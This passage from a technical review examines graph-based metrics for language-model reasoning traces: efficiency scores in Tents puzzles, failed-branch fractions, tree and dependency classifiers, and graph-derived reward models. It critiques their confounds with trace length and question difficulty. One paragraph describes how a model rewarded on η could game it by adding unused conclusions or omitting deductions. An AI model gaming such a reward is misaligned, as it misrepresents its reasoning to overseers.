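| Restatements per distinct claim | 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.50 |
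| Number of claims in the graph | −0.33 | −0.48 to −0.14 |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation resamples the 85 traces as if they were independent. Many of them share a puzzle, since each model wrote three traces on each of three puzzles per grid size.

The paper concludes from the first row that length does not predict the quality of reasoning, but that figure combines three models that behave differently. The correlation between length and η is −0.40 within DeepSeek's traces and within Qwen3's, and +0.18 within Kimi's. Length also predicts claim accuracy better than η does. The correlation between length and accuracy is −0.58 overall and between −0.32 and −0.77 within a single grid size, so longer traces contain a larger share of false claims. The researchers attribute this to difficulty, since harder puzzles produce both longer traces and more errors. That may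 be right, but puzzles of the same size would then have to differ considerably in difficulty.

A simpler measure, the share of claims in the solution subgraph, also correlates more strongly with claim accuracy than η does (0.58 against 0.33). The paper's comparison of η with elementary graph statistics does not include this share.

The paper says that entropy penalizes restated claims, yet traces with more restatements have a higher η. It suggests that repeating key constraints may help a model keep track of them. Another possible reason is that restated claims about fixed facts merge into their first occurrence in the graph, so repeating them adds no nodes.

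Longer traces tend to contain more verification relative to solution. The ratio of claims in the verification subgraph to claims in the solution subgraph correlates with token count at 0.53, and the researchers infer that extra tokens go mainly into checking. But the correlation combines all grid sizes, and the verification subgraph also includes consequences that check nothing, so part of the increase may come from larger grids with more cells to rule out.

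### Poor reasoning or necessary search

The best evidence that a low η reflects poor reasoning comes from failed attempts. Berdoz and colleagues compared 10 incorrect Tents traces with 35 correct ones on grids of the same sizes. The incorrect traces had an average η of 0.055, compared with 0.127 for the correct ones. They were also larger, with 256 claims compared with 168, and their first errors came earlier. However, the sample includes only 10 incorrect traces from three models, and a model stuck on a hard instance will naturally write down more possibilities.

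According to the manual for *Tents* in Simon Tatham's Portable Puzzle Collection, harder levels need more complex deductions, but no level currently requires guesswork or backtracking. A solver must still search for the next deduction. It may examine three trees before it reaches one whose tent has only one possible place, and if it writes down the candidate places for all three, it may never use some of those claims.

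Comparing traces on the same puzzle would help separate the effects of the solver from those of the task. In the one pair the paper shows, Qwen3 235B solved the same Tents instance twice, with an η of 0.059 and 0.362, so the lower value was not inherent to the puzzle. The researchers collected three traces per puzzle from each model and could have tested whether the more efficient trace usually has fewer false claims, but they report no such test.

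On other tasks, search can improve accuracy enough to justify the extra steps. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, trained small models on artificial traces with a set number of wrong turns, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, Qwen2.5-3B reached 38.9% accuracy after training on traces with no wrong turns, 69.7% with one and 32.4% with three. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B reached 11.8% with no wrong turns and 32.1% with five. On the easiest task, a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, traces without wrong turns worked best.

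Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, found a similar effect when they trained small language models from scratch to find the route with the lowest total weight through a layered network. Traces that worked layer by layer averaged 33 steps, while traces that followed one route to the end and then backtracked averaged 58. Models trained on the longer traces did better on new networks, even with the same number of training tokens and therefore fewer examples. Padding the layer-by-layer traces with repeated steps did not help, so the advantage did not come from length alone.

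Both experiments concern what a model learns from a trace, and neither calculates η, but they suggest that not every unused branch is a fault. A low η on a solved puzzle is therefore a reason to check what the unused claims in the trace were for.

### Claims that no program can check

The formula for η doesn't use the correctness of any claim, so it could apply to any graph with a known C*. Berdoz and colleagues suggest extending the method to mathematics, where software can verify equations, and to code, where unit tests offer a partial check. The obvious C* for a competition problem with a numerical answer is the answer itself, but there is no agreed smallest set of claims for a proof or a policy argument. Changing |C*| changes η even when the graph stays the same.

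Without a program to check the claims, it would also be harder to test whether η measures anything useful. In Tents, the researchers could compare η with claim accuracy and first-error depth. In domains without such a program, a language model would have to supply the correctness labels as well as the claims and edges, and one misreading of the trace could affect all three. Even a correct graph of the text may not match what the model that wrote the trace relied on.

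The researchers also propose using η as a training reward alongside a reward for correct answers, and they list gaming of the metric as a risk. The small graphs above suggest that a model with a direct chain of deductions could raise its η by adding a conclusion it never uses, or by leaving the deductions out of the trace.

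## Failed attempts as dead-end branches

An abandoned branch uses tokens, and it may also do harm because its text stays in the context while the model writes everything that follows. Feng and colleagues first asked whether traces with more abandoned steps are more likely to end in wrong answers. They then removed failed branches from traces and let the model continue.

### How the annotator draws a failed branch

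Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, writes each graph as code for Graphviz, a program that draws diagrams. The prompt specifies one node per distinct reasoning step, with failed attempts in light pink. An edge runs from step A to step B if B uses information from A. A new attempt must branch from the ancestor where it starts, not from the dead end before it. If a model tries a substitution, gives up and draws a diagram instead, the diagram step branches from the last step that both attempts share.

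The failed-step fraction is the share of nodes coloured pink. All the graphs compiled without error, but this shows only that Claude wrote valid code. Feng and colleagues give no agreement figure for the colours, though they do give one for the labels behind another measure, the share of a trace that goes to review (checking, restating or undoing earlier material). A second annotator model, Llama 4 Maverick, agreed with their own review labels about 90% of the time on 30 traces.

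### What the fraction predicts

The study covers ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model generated 16 traces per question for 300 questions from American mathematics competitions (the HARP dataset, 50 from each of six difficulty levels) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

Hard questions produce both longer traces and more wrong answers, so a plain correlation would mix the effect of the trace with that of the question. Feng and colleagues therefore compare traces only with other traces on the same question. If m is the measure and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they correlate

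m − (average m for the question) with y − (average y for the question),

and leave out questions that a model always or never solved.

The failed-step fraction had a significant negative correlation with correctness for all ten models on both datasets. For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were also more often correct, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in mathematics when it reviewed more. The correlations in mathematics were most consistent on the three hardest levels. The paper shows the size of each correlation as a shade on a colour scale, so it is hard to say how much better the fraction predicts correctness than length does.

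These correlations compare traces from the same model. When the researchers compared averages across models, they found no consistent pattern, so a low fraction is not a good reason to prefer one model to another.

The correlation could also arise without dead ends causing any harm. If none of a model's attempts works and it ends with a guess, the trace has a high failed-step fraction and probably a wrong answer. The high fraction then reflects the model's failure to find a solution rather than causing it.

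### Choosing among finished traces

In the first of their two interventions, Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem and submitted the answer from the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. This gained roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and produced significant gains for every model on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review also helped most models, but less.

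Claude was the weakest of the models at mathematics and did not have the correct answers when it drew the graphs, so the gains are unlikely to have come simply from Claude solving the problems itself. But the comparison did not include a majority vote, the obvious alternative when 64 answers are available.

The researchers call this causal evidence, but it shows only that the fraction of failed steps is a useful predictor. Choosing a different trace changes which answer someone submits without changing how the model wrote the traces. Selecting traces with few failed steps would work just as well if those steps were a harmless by-product of confusion.

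On a further 180 HARP questions, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced Qwen's accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that the questions were in Qwen's training data, but the result is still puzzling because memorisation should make short answers right more often.

### Deleting a branch before the model continues

The second intervention changes what the model reads. Feng and colleagues took 80 HARP traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS 120B, all with wrong answers. Claude marked where each failed branch began and quoted the first 20 words of every step, which a program matched to the original text. The model then continued from one of three prefixes:

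- the original text up to the end of the failed branch;
- the reduced text, which stops before the branch begins;
- the reduced text plus a short summary of the branch.

The researchers did this separately for the first and the last failed branch, with eight continuations each time, or 11,520 in all. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model and branch | Original | Reduced | Reduced with summary |
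|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. This is much better evidence of harm than the selection result, because the question, the model and the earlier text stay the same. It also suggests that a failed attempt still affects the model after it writes "wait, that doesn't work".

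The reduced text is always shorter, so length could account for some of the gain. Feng and colleagues set no token limit on the continuations, so the gain can't be due to longer prefixes leaving too little room to finish. The table also allows a rough check on the effect of length. The text gets longer between the end of the first failed branch and the start of the last, yet accuracy rose from 20.9% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and fell only from 28.1% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS. The check is rough because in traces with a single failed branch, the first branch is also the last.

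A cleaner test would delete an equally long stretch of successful steps. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a similar length control, although for a different purpose. Accuracy was 98.95% with full traces, 93.70% after graph-based pruning, and 73.60% after plain truncation to the same length. Accuracy can evidently depend much more on which steps are removed than on how much text is removed.

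The choice of traces is a more serious problem. In a trace that ends in a wrong answer, the chance of success has to fall somewhere, whether or not the model follows a dead end. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves a question half the time, and that after a certain step its chance is either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. The average is still 50%, so the step does no harm overall. But nine in ten wrong traces come from the unlucky side, and among the wrong traces the average chance after the step is

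0.9 · 10% + 0.1 · 90% = 18%.

Cutting those traces just before the step would appear to raise accuracy from 18% to 50%.

Accuracy can also fall very early. *Re²* (2026) had models continue from shortened responses and found that, for most wrong responses, accuracy had already dropped significantly after the first 20% of the text. To show that failed branches are especially harmful, a study would need to find that removing them improves accuracy more than removing other passages from the same wrong traces. It would also help to test the effect of removing failed branches from traces that ended correctly.

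### Lost warnings and lingering errors

A failed attempt can also be useful, because the model can use it to avoid trying the same thing again. The version with a summary was meant to keep that information, but it did worse than plain deletion in all four comparisons, and for the first branch in GPT-OSS's traces it lost most of the gain from deletion. Perhaps the warning didn't help much, or even a brief mention of the failed idea made the model more likely to return to it.

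Related experiments support the second explanation. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put wrong draft solutions in the prompt and told models to check them before solving the problem afresh. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy on the puzzles they selected fell from 77.3% with no draft to 56.9% with one wrong draft. Across models, the new solutions were closer in structure to the draft than solutions written without it. Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks when the researchers told the models outright that the draft was wrong.

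Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so the drop does not come from the longer prompt alone. But a complete draft in the prompt differs from a branch that the model wrote and rejected. The drop also varied by model. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on AIME 2024, while the Nemotron models partly recovered when they identified the error themselves, and in some cases did better than without a draft.

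Deleting a failed attempt can lead the model to make the same mistake again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied small language models that call software tools. Leaving a failed call in the context made the models more likely to repeat it, but deleting it and retrying led to the most repetition of any arrangement tested, because deletion restored the context that had produced the failure. Feng and colleagues report how often the continuations were correct, but not how often they re-entered the deleted branch.

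In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026), a program removed each attempt from the context of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model as soon as the model had written down the outcome. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell by a relative 8.76%, which suggests that a summary can leave out something the model needs. The drop doesn't contradict the deletion result, because this method discards the working of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

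### Jumps between attempts

Colouring each node shows little about how the model moved from one attempt to the next. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace in two layers. The first is a tree of partial solutions, in which each node builds on its parent. The second lists the nodes in the order the model visited them and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. Verification and backtracking both return to an earlier node, but only backtracking starts a new line of reasoning there.

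The following tree, adapted from an example in the paper, has three attempts at making 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12:

```
3, 11, 11, 12 ──┬──> 11+11 = 22 ──┬──> 22−3 = 19 ──> 19+12 = 31
                │                 │
                │                 └──> 12÷3 = 4 ───> 22+4 = 26
                │
                └──> 11÷11 = 1 ──────> 3−1 = 2 ────> 2×12 = 24
```

Jump distance is the average number of edges between the ends of successive attempts. The path from 31 to 26 has four edges because both attempts start with 22. The path from 26 to 24 has six because the model returned to the original numbers. The jump distance is therefore 5. A short distance means the model varied its last idea, and a long one means it started further back.

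Zeng and colleagues also count the attempts and calculate the share that succeed (here one in three), the share of moves that are verification, and the share of attempts that come after the first correct one. Their last measure, forgetting, is whether a model recalculates the end of an attempt it has already completed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts both layers. On 82 Game of 24 traces with known trees, its output scored about 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in both layers. Those traces may be easier to parse than ordinary ones, because Gemini wrote them from trees prepared in advance and people then corrected them. For real traces on the MATH-500 benchmark, human reviewers judged 80% to 81% of the extractions correct.

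The measures can differ between models with similar accuracy, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta. R1 made more attempts and longer jumps, but a larger share of Grok's attempts succeeded. On the Game of 24, the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B were barely more successful per attempt than the ordinary models they came from. They solved more puzzles because they made more attempts, which presumably also produced more failed steps.

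A selection experiment also supports this. Zeng and colleagues took three answers to each Game of 24 puzzle and chose the one whose trace had the largest jump distance. Accuracy was 82% for QwQ-32B and 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, compared with 76% and 77% for a majority vote. A vote among three is a weak baseline here because one puzzle can have several correct answers.

More exploration helped in this game, whereas fewer failed steps helped in the tests by Feng and colleagues. The two papers use different measures and different tasks, and neither compares the measures on the same traces. In the Game of 24, a model can easily check that 26 is not 24, so a failed attempt does little to mislead it about whether it has finished, but on a competition problem a wrong approach can produce a plausible answer.

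### Judging a step by how the attempt ended

In the tree above, 11 + 11 = 22 is correct arithmetic and a sensible thing to try. Readers can tell that it is part of a failed attempt only if they know that 31 and 26 came next. In their prompt, Feng and colleagues ask for failed attempts to be coloured pink, but they do not specify which steps of an attempt to colour. The tree has ten nodes, counting one for the final answer, so the failed-step fraction is 0.2 if only the two wrong results are pink and 0.5 if the whole upper branch is.

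For mathematics problems, Zeng and colleagues instruct the annotator to mark an attempt as abandoned if the model later starts a different method, even if it did not give up the first one immediately. A step can therefore be labelled as abandoned because of a late change of method, even if it was part of the leading approach when the model wrote it.

For some tasks, a program can determine whether a branch was really dead. No combination of 22, 3 and 12 makes 24, so the upper branch was already dead after its first step. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) run this kind of check on Qwen3-8B traces for the Game of 24, logic puzzles and planning problems. A language model identifies what each step does, and a program checks whether a correct solution is still reachable.

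Their results show that abandonment is a poor sign of failure. A common method would flag some steps containing phrases such as "alternatively" as giving up too early, but half of these steps left a branch that was already dead. When the model abandoned a branch that could still succeed, it returned to that branch in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task. Traces with such an abandonment were hardly more likely to end in a wrong answer than others of the same length on the same task (an odds ratio of 1.07). The main drawback was the text written in the meantime, typically about a fifth of the trace.

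Even with this check, human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that the system flagged as giving up on something achievable. Li and colleagues explain that one can rarely tell from the text whether a branch could still have succeeded. If they are right, an annotator model that has only the text can hardly do better, and for most mathematics problems no program is available to check this.

A failed attempt can also contribute to the answer. When a model assumes that a number is even, reaches a contradiction and concludes that it is odd, the abandoned case is part of the proof. The 70 in s4 of the counting example is similar. Removing the pink steps from the finished trace and keeping the rest would leave s7 subtracting 10 from a number that no longer appears. The deletion experiment could not reveal such a dependence because it discarded everything after the branch and let the model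 write a new continuation, where it could recalculate whatever it needed.

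## Predicting a correct answer from the shape of the trace

Feng and colleagues counted failed steps using an annotator model that read the text. Other researchers draw the graph, remove the words, and train a classifier to predict from the graph alone whether the answer is correct. Such a classifier has to beat two simpler predictors. One only counts tokens, and it does better than guessing because the length of a trace partly reflects the difficulty of the question. The other always predicts "correct", so it is right 60% of the time if the model answers 60% of the questions correctly.

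### A tree of returns to earlier stages

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, present a tool called LCoT2Tree, which converts a trace into a tree in five stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes a numbered summary of the reasoning, leaving out errors, backtracking and most checks.
2. A program cuts the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
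3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the summary.
4. It labels each thought as a continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification of the thought before it.
5. A program arranges the thoughts in a tree, using the step numbers as depths.

When a thought moves on to a later step of the summary, the program attaches it below the latest node. If the thought returns to an earlier step or repeats the current one, the program starts a new branch from the most recent node one level above that step. For example, if the latest node is at step 3 and the next thought covers steps 1 to 3 again, the program goes back to the root and adds three new nodes in a row.

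A branch therefore means that the text has gone back to an earlier stage, not that one step depends on another. The tree also changes with the wording of the trace. In the counting example, the only phrase on the list is the "Wait" in s5, so the trace has two thoughts, s1 to s4 and s5 to s10. These would probably form a single line, with the check inside the second thought. If s8 began with "Let me verify" instead of "Check", the check would become a third thought. It would have to match a step the trace had already reached, so it would start a new branch.

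The classifier is a graph neural network. It starts with five numbers for each node: the position of its thought, its depth, its number of children, the number of nodes so far at its depth, and the number of tokens so far. These give the network information about length as well as shape. The network updates each node's numbers using those of neighbouring nodes, then averages the results to make one prediction for the whole graph.

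Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses from each of five models on each of four benchmarks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Tree | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.1% | 78.4% | 5.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 4.8 |
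| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0% | 72.5% | 12.5 |

The average over the four benchmarks and a test that combines them is 69.0% for length and 74.7% for the tree. Length alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points by which the tree beats guessing. The other 6 points may not all come from shape, because the network can combine length with other features in more complicated ways than the logistic regression used for the length baseline.

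Some of the gain may also come from the classifier recognising the question. The programming data, for instance, consist of 16 responses to each of 167 problems. Jiang and colleagues trained on four fifths of the responses and tested on the rest, but they do not mention keeping all responses to one problem in the same set. If responses to the same problem were in both sets, the classifier could have learned what trees a hard problem usually produces.

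Their results show that the trees contain information about the question. The same kind of classifier distinguished MATH traces from GPQA traces with 83.5% accuracy, while length was no better than guessing. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, so the gain may be largest there partly because the classifier distinguishes easy subjects from hard ones. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only traces on the same question.

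The classifier could also identify which model wrote a trace. On GPQA, it distinguished DeepSeek-32B (the Qwen-32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) from Grok 3 mini with 99.4% accuracy and from Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro with 95.2%. It was less accurate at distinguishing DeepSeek-32B from DeepSeek-R1 (75.3%) and QwQ-32B (61.6%). Jiang and colleagues attribute the sharp contrast with Grok to differences in architecture and training. But they also split Grok's and Seed's traces at a longer list of phrases, including "Now" and "Let's check", so some of the difference may come from how the traces were split.

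### Too many branches or too few

To find out which parts of a tree led to a prediction of failure, Jiang and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a program that searches for the part of a graph that matters most to a classifier's output. They describe four patterns in the wrong responses:

- many explorations or checks branching from one node;
- many thoughts at the same step;
- a nearly straight path to a much deeper step;
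- a jump over several steps.

So both too much and too little branching appear among the signs of failure. The counts come from 100 wrong responses across three tasks, so they don't show how common the patterns are in correct ones. A good textbook solution also follows a nearly straight path. GNNExplainer explains the classifier, so a pattern it highlights may be a sign of a hard question rather than the reason the model got it wrong.

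The scores helped somewhat in choosing among ten responses. On MATH problems that DeepSeek-32B had missed at least twice in ten attempts, picking the response with the best tree score gave 66.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for picking the shortest. A simple majority vote did better, at 80.4%. Weighting the votes by tree score raised this to 82.5% but made no difference for QwQ-32B.

With DeepSeek-32B, the tree score selected a correct program for 61.5% of LiveCodeBench problems. The paper gives conflicting results for a process reward model, which scores each step from its text. The reward model's accuracy is about six points lower than the tree score's in the main text, but slightly higher, at 62.9%, in the appendix table.

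### Support, contradiction and independence

The graphs in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* can show two results being combined, which a tree cannot. Each node is a step made up of neighbouring paragraphs. DeepSeek-V3 proposes several groupings, and a program chooses the one that scores best on three criteria: similar paragraphs within each step, different content in adjacent steps, and a suitable average length. The target number of steps is the square root of the number of paragraphs, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 30. The target for a trace of 100 paragraphs is therefore ten steps, however its reasoning is organised.

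DeepSeek-V3 then reads all the steps and judges whether each earlier step supports, contradicts or is independent of each later one. The researchers repeat this until the results are stable and calculate

w = (share of "support" judgments) − (share of "contradict" judgments).

They typically record support (+1) if w is at least 0.4, contradiction (−1) if it is −0.3 or lower, and no edge (0) otherwise. If six of ten readings show support and one shows a contradiction, w is 0.5 and the graph gets a supporting edge. If five show support and two show a contradiction, w is 0.3 and there is no edge.

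Besides the branching and convergence ratios, the paper uses exploration density, the number of edges divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes:

density = |E| / ( |V| · (|V| − 1) ).

The name is misleading because density also rises when a proof uses each result several times without exploring alternatives. The branching ratio has a similar problem, since a fact used in two later steps counts as a branch.

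The researchers tested three models on GPQA-Diamond, which they converted from multiple choice to open questions. They compared prompts with no examples, prompts with concise solutions written by people, and prompts with long solutions written by a reasoning model. Each cell below gives accuracy followed by the branching ratio.

| Model | No examples | Concise examples | Long examples |
|---|---|---|---|
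| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | 44.5%, 0.56 | 41.2%, 0.25 | 32.7%, 0.24 |
| Qwen-14B, distilled from R1 | 51.8%, 0.61 | 48.5%, 0.26 | 45.3%, 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.2%, 0.84 | 53.7%, 0.53 | 50.1%, 0.28 |

The paper reports correlations with accuracy of 0.68 for exploration density, 0.67 for the branching ratio and 0.68 for the convergence ratio. Correlating the nine averages for each measure with accuracy gives exactly these values, so the paper apparently compared combinations of model and prompt, not individual traces. The correlations therefore don't show that a trace with more branches is more likely to be correct than another trace on the same question. They might arise because larger models are more accurate and write more connected text, and because adding examples to the prompt reduces both.

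The researchers suggest that the models imitate the structure of the examples. That fits the concise examples, which are mostly linear. It fits the long ones less well, because they contain plenty of exploration and checking but led to the lowest branching ratios.

These results do not really conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that heavy branching can be a sign of failure. In LCoT2Tree, a branch is a return to an earlier stage of the solution, while in these graphs it is a step linked to more than one later step.

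### Typed and scored dependencies

Banfi and colleagues tested a richer graph, called CoT2Graph, against LCoT2Tree. For every pair of steps, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the question and both steps, then chooses one of these relations:

| Relation | What it means for the later step |
|---|---|
| Inference | It follows directly from the earlier step |
| Background | It uses facts or assumptions from the earlier step |
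| Observation | It comments on the earlier step or is loosely related to it |
| Meta-reflection | It plans or checks the reasoning without advancing it |
| Repetition | It expresses the same content |
| None | It has no meaningful relation to the earlier step |

Edge strength ranges from 0 to 10. A score of 1 to 3 means the link is weak, 4 to 6 means the earlier step is useful but unnecessary, 7 or 8 means it is a main premise, and 9 or 10 means the later step follows from it alone. A trace of 62 steps, the average for one of the models tested, has 1,891 pairs of steps to judge.

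If merging the repeated steps leaves several edges between the same two nodes, a program keeps the strongest.

To check Llama's labels, two people and a Claude model labelled 95 pairs from three traces. Their majority label matched Llama's for 85.3% of the pairs. The researchers chose similar numbers of pairs for most relations, so this figure does not describe a typical graph, in which many pairs may be unrelated. Of the 19 pairs that Llama had marked "none", the majority found a relation in three. The sample is small, but the same error rate across well over a thousand pairs would leave out many edges.

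The classifier receives each step's position and its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, along with the types and strengths of the edges. It does not receive the text. This is how accurately it predicted correct answers on GPQA:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length alone | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
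| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

CoT2Graph had the highest accuracy for all three models, beating LCoT2Tree by 1.8 to 2.5 points. For the first model, the figures are averages over 11 random splits with 100 test traces each. CoT2Graph's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across those splits, so its advantage over LCoT2Tree is about as large as the variation between splits.

These figures are also hard to compare with guessing, because the test data, unlike the training data, were not balanced between correct and wrong answers, and the paper doesn't report the share that were correct. CoT2Graph's macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives both classes equal weight, was 62.0%, 58.2% and 51.5% for the three models. Coin tosses would score about 50% on balanced data and slightly less on unbalanced data, so the graph apparently adds very little for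 MiMo.

Banfi and colleagues also trained the classifier on one model's traces and tested it on another's. Training on MiMo and testing on the 7B Qwen model gave a macro F1 of 60.7%, while the reverse gave 50.0%. They infer that reinforcement learning gave MiMo's traces a richer structure that covers the patterns in Qwen's. A simpler explanation is that MiMo's traces are hard to classify, since no classifier, including the one trained on them, scored above 51.5% on them.

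### The part played by length and labels

Banfi and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the graphs for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length alone | 65.9% |
| Features of each step in order, without edges | 66.1% |
| Edges and strengths, without types | 66.1% |
| Averages of all node and edge features | 68.4% |
| The full graph | 70.5% |

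Without the edge types, the graph predicts correctness hardly better than length does. A language model assigns the types from the text, so they summarize the content of the steps and are not purely a matter of shape, even though the classifier is not given the text itself. Simply averaging the features gives 68.4%, so knowing which step connects to which adds about two points.

Small differences in this test may not be meaningful. Hiding only the inference label lowered accuracy to 63.0%, which is worse than hiding all the labels. Adding a numerical representation of each step's text also lowered accuracy, to 64.8%, perhaps because the classifier had only a few hundred traces to learn from.

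The full classifier can still use length too, because each node includes its position both as a number and as a share of the total. For example, a node that is 15th and a quarter of the way through must belong to a trace of 60 nodes. The models were also limited to about 16,000 tokens, so a trace that reached this limit before giving an answer would be both long and wrong.

Choosing among several answers to the same question is a better test, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. Banfi and colleagues sampled five answers per question on MMLU-Pro. On average, 43.2% of the answers were correct. Picking the answer with the best graph score raised this to 54.5%, compared with 51.6% for the best method without a graph. Combining the graph score with the model's token-level uncertainty gave 56.1%. A method that always found a correct answer when there was one would reach 68.3%. The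 graph score appears to help, but the comparison doesn't include a majority vote. The graph score's 2.9-point lead over the best method without a graph is also only about five questions if the test used only the 30% of the 600 questions set aside for it.

### Redundant steps and mistaken steps

GPT-5 Mini labelled each step as relevant, redundant or irrelevant, and separately as correct, partially wrong or hallucinated. "Hallucinated" covers any serious error within a step, including a wrong calculation. A second graph neural network then predicted these labels from the graph alone.

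The classifier correctly identified 65.2% of the relevant steps and 66.5% of the redundant ones, but only 7.0% of the partially wrong steps and 7.9% of the hallucinated ones. Banfi and colleagues conclude that redundancy shows in how a step relates to its neighbours, while hallucination is a fault inside the step. This is plausible, since the wrong step 70 − 10 = 50 can occupy the same place in a graph as the correct step 70 − 10 = 60. However, a classifier can also score this low on some labels because it has learned to give nearly every step the most common label. Redundancy may also be easier to detect partly because Llama had already checked for repetition when drawing the graph.

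### Where the 49% loss comes from

Banfi and colleagues divide the inefficiency of a trace into two parts. If L is the number of steps, L_merged the number after merging repetitions, and L_path the length of a shortened path through the graph, then

verification loss = (L − L_merged) / L

path inefficiency = (L_merged − L_path) / L.

Across the three models, the averages were 6.6% and 49.0%. The paper describes path inefficiency as steps that can be removed or are poorly ordered, and concludes that most redundancy in long traces is not useful checking.

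But the order of the steps doesn't affect the 49%. The algorithm first deletes every step that GPT-5 Mini labelled redundant or irrelevant, then visits each remaining step once. Suppose a trace has ten steps, merging removes one, and GPT-5 Mini labels three more redundant or irrelevant. The path has six steps whatever their order, and the path inefficiency is 30%. The 49% is therefore the share of steps that GPT-5 Mini labelled unnecessary, beyond those already merged.

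The term "verification loss" is also questionable, because the measure counts only repeated content and leaves out checks that use a different method. If GPT-5 Mini labels such a check redundant, the check counts as path inefficiency.

Both losses grow with trace length. Path inefficiency averages 25.1% in the shortest third of the traces and 72.6% in the longest. For the longest third of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces, the two losses add up to 98.9%, leaving about one step in ninety. That seems too little to solve graduate-level science problems. Many of these traces may have got stuck in loops, or GPT-5 Mini may have judged long traces too harshly.

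The researchers also use this path to find steps that came before their prerequisites. These violations were about seven percentage points more common for steps with errors than for correct ones. But every edge originally runs from an earlier step to a later one, so a step can come before its prerequisite only after merging has created a cycle. The violations may therefore reflect errors near repeated passages more than steps the model skipped.

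### Early planning and overloaded synthesis

Banfi and colleagues also used GNNExplainer to find which steps mattered most to the classifier's predictions. When the classifier rightly predicted a correct answer, the most important steps were in the first 20% to 25% of the trace, which they found was mostly problem setup and planning. When it rightly predicted a wrong answer, importance shifted towards the middle, especially to steps with many incoming edges. The researchers call these steps "synthesis sinks" because they combine several lines of reasoning.

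The way the graph is built encourages part of this pattern. Edges run only forward, so before merging, the first step of a 62-step trace can have up to 61 outgoing edges and no incoming ones, and the reverse is true of the last step. Early steps will tend to look like planners even if they only restate the question. Longer traces also leave room for more incoming edges, and the paper notes that wrong traces are typically longer.

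Banfi and colleagues acknowledge that the importance scores explain the classifier, not the language model, and that the highlighted steps may not have caused the error. Testing whether early planning helps would require changing the plan and letting the model continue, as Feng and colleagues did with failed branches.

### Comparing correct traces with each other

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *DAG-MATH*, separates the quality of a trace from the correctness of its answer. It compares only traces that answer the same question correctly, so differences in question difficulty or in the share of correct answers can't affect the comparison.

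A language model links each step to one or more earlier steps, but it can choose only from the current main line and a few ends of other branches, which limits the connections that the graph can show. A program then collapses each unbranched run of steps into one node. A language model summarises every node to show the overall structure, and reads the full text along the main path to the answer for the details. DeepSeek-V3.2 compares two traces for efficiency and effectiveness at both levels and gives an overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues then swap the order of the two traces, repeat the comparison and keep only consistent verdicts.

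They trained a reward model on 103,000 of these comparisons to score new traces directly from their text. On about 1,500 further pairs, it agreed with the graph-based verdict 88.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed 78.6% of the time when it compared the plain texts without a graph. Most of the shortfall came from 232 ties, and when it chose a winner, it agreed 93% of the time. The graph mainly helped to settle close comparisons and seldom reversed a clear preference.

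Although the reward model learned only from correct traces, it also helped identify correct answers. On AIME 2024, using it to choose the best of 16 traces from Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 44.7% to 64.0%. Adding it as a reward in reinforcement learning raised average scores by about two to four points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

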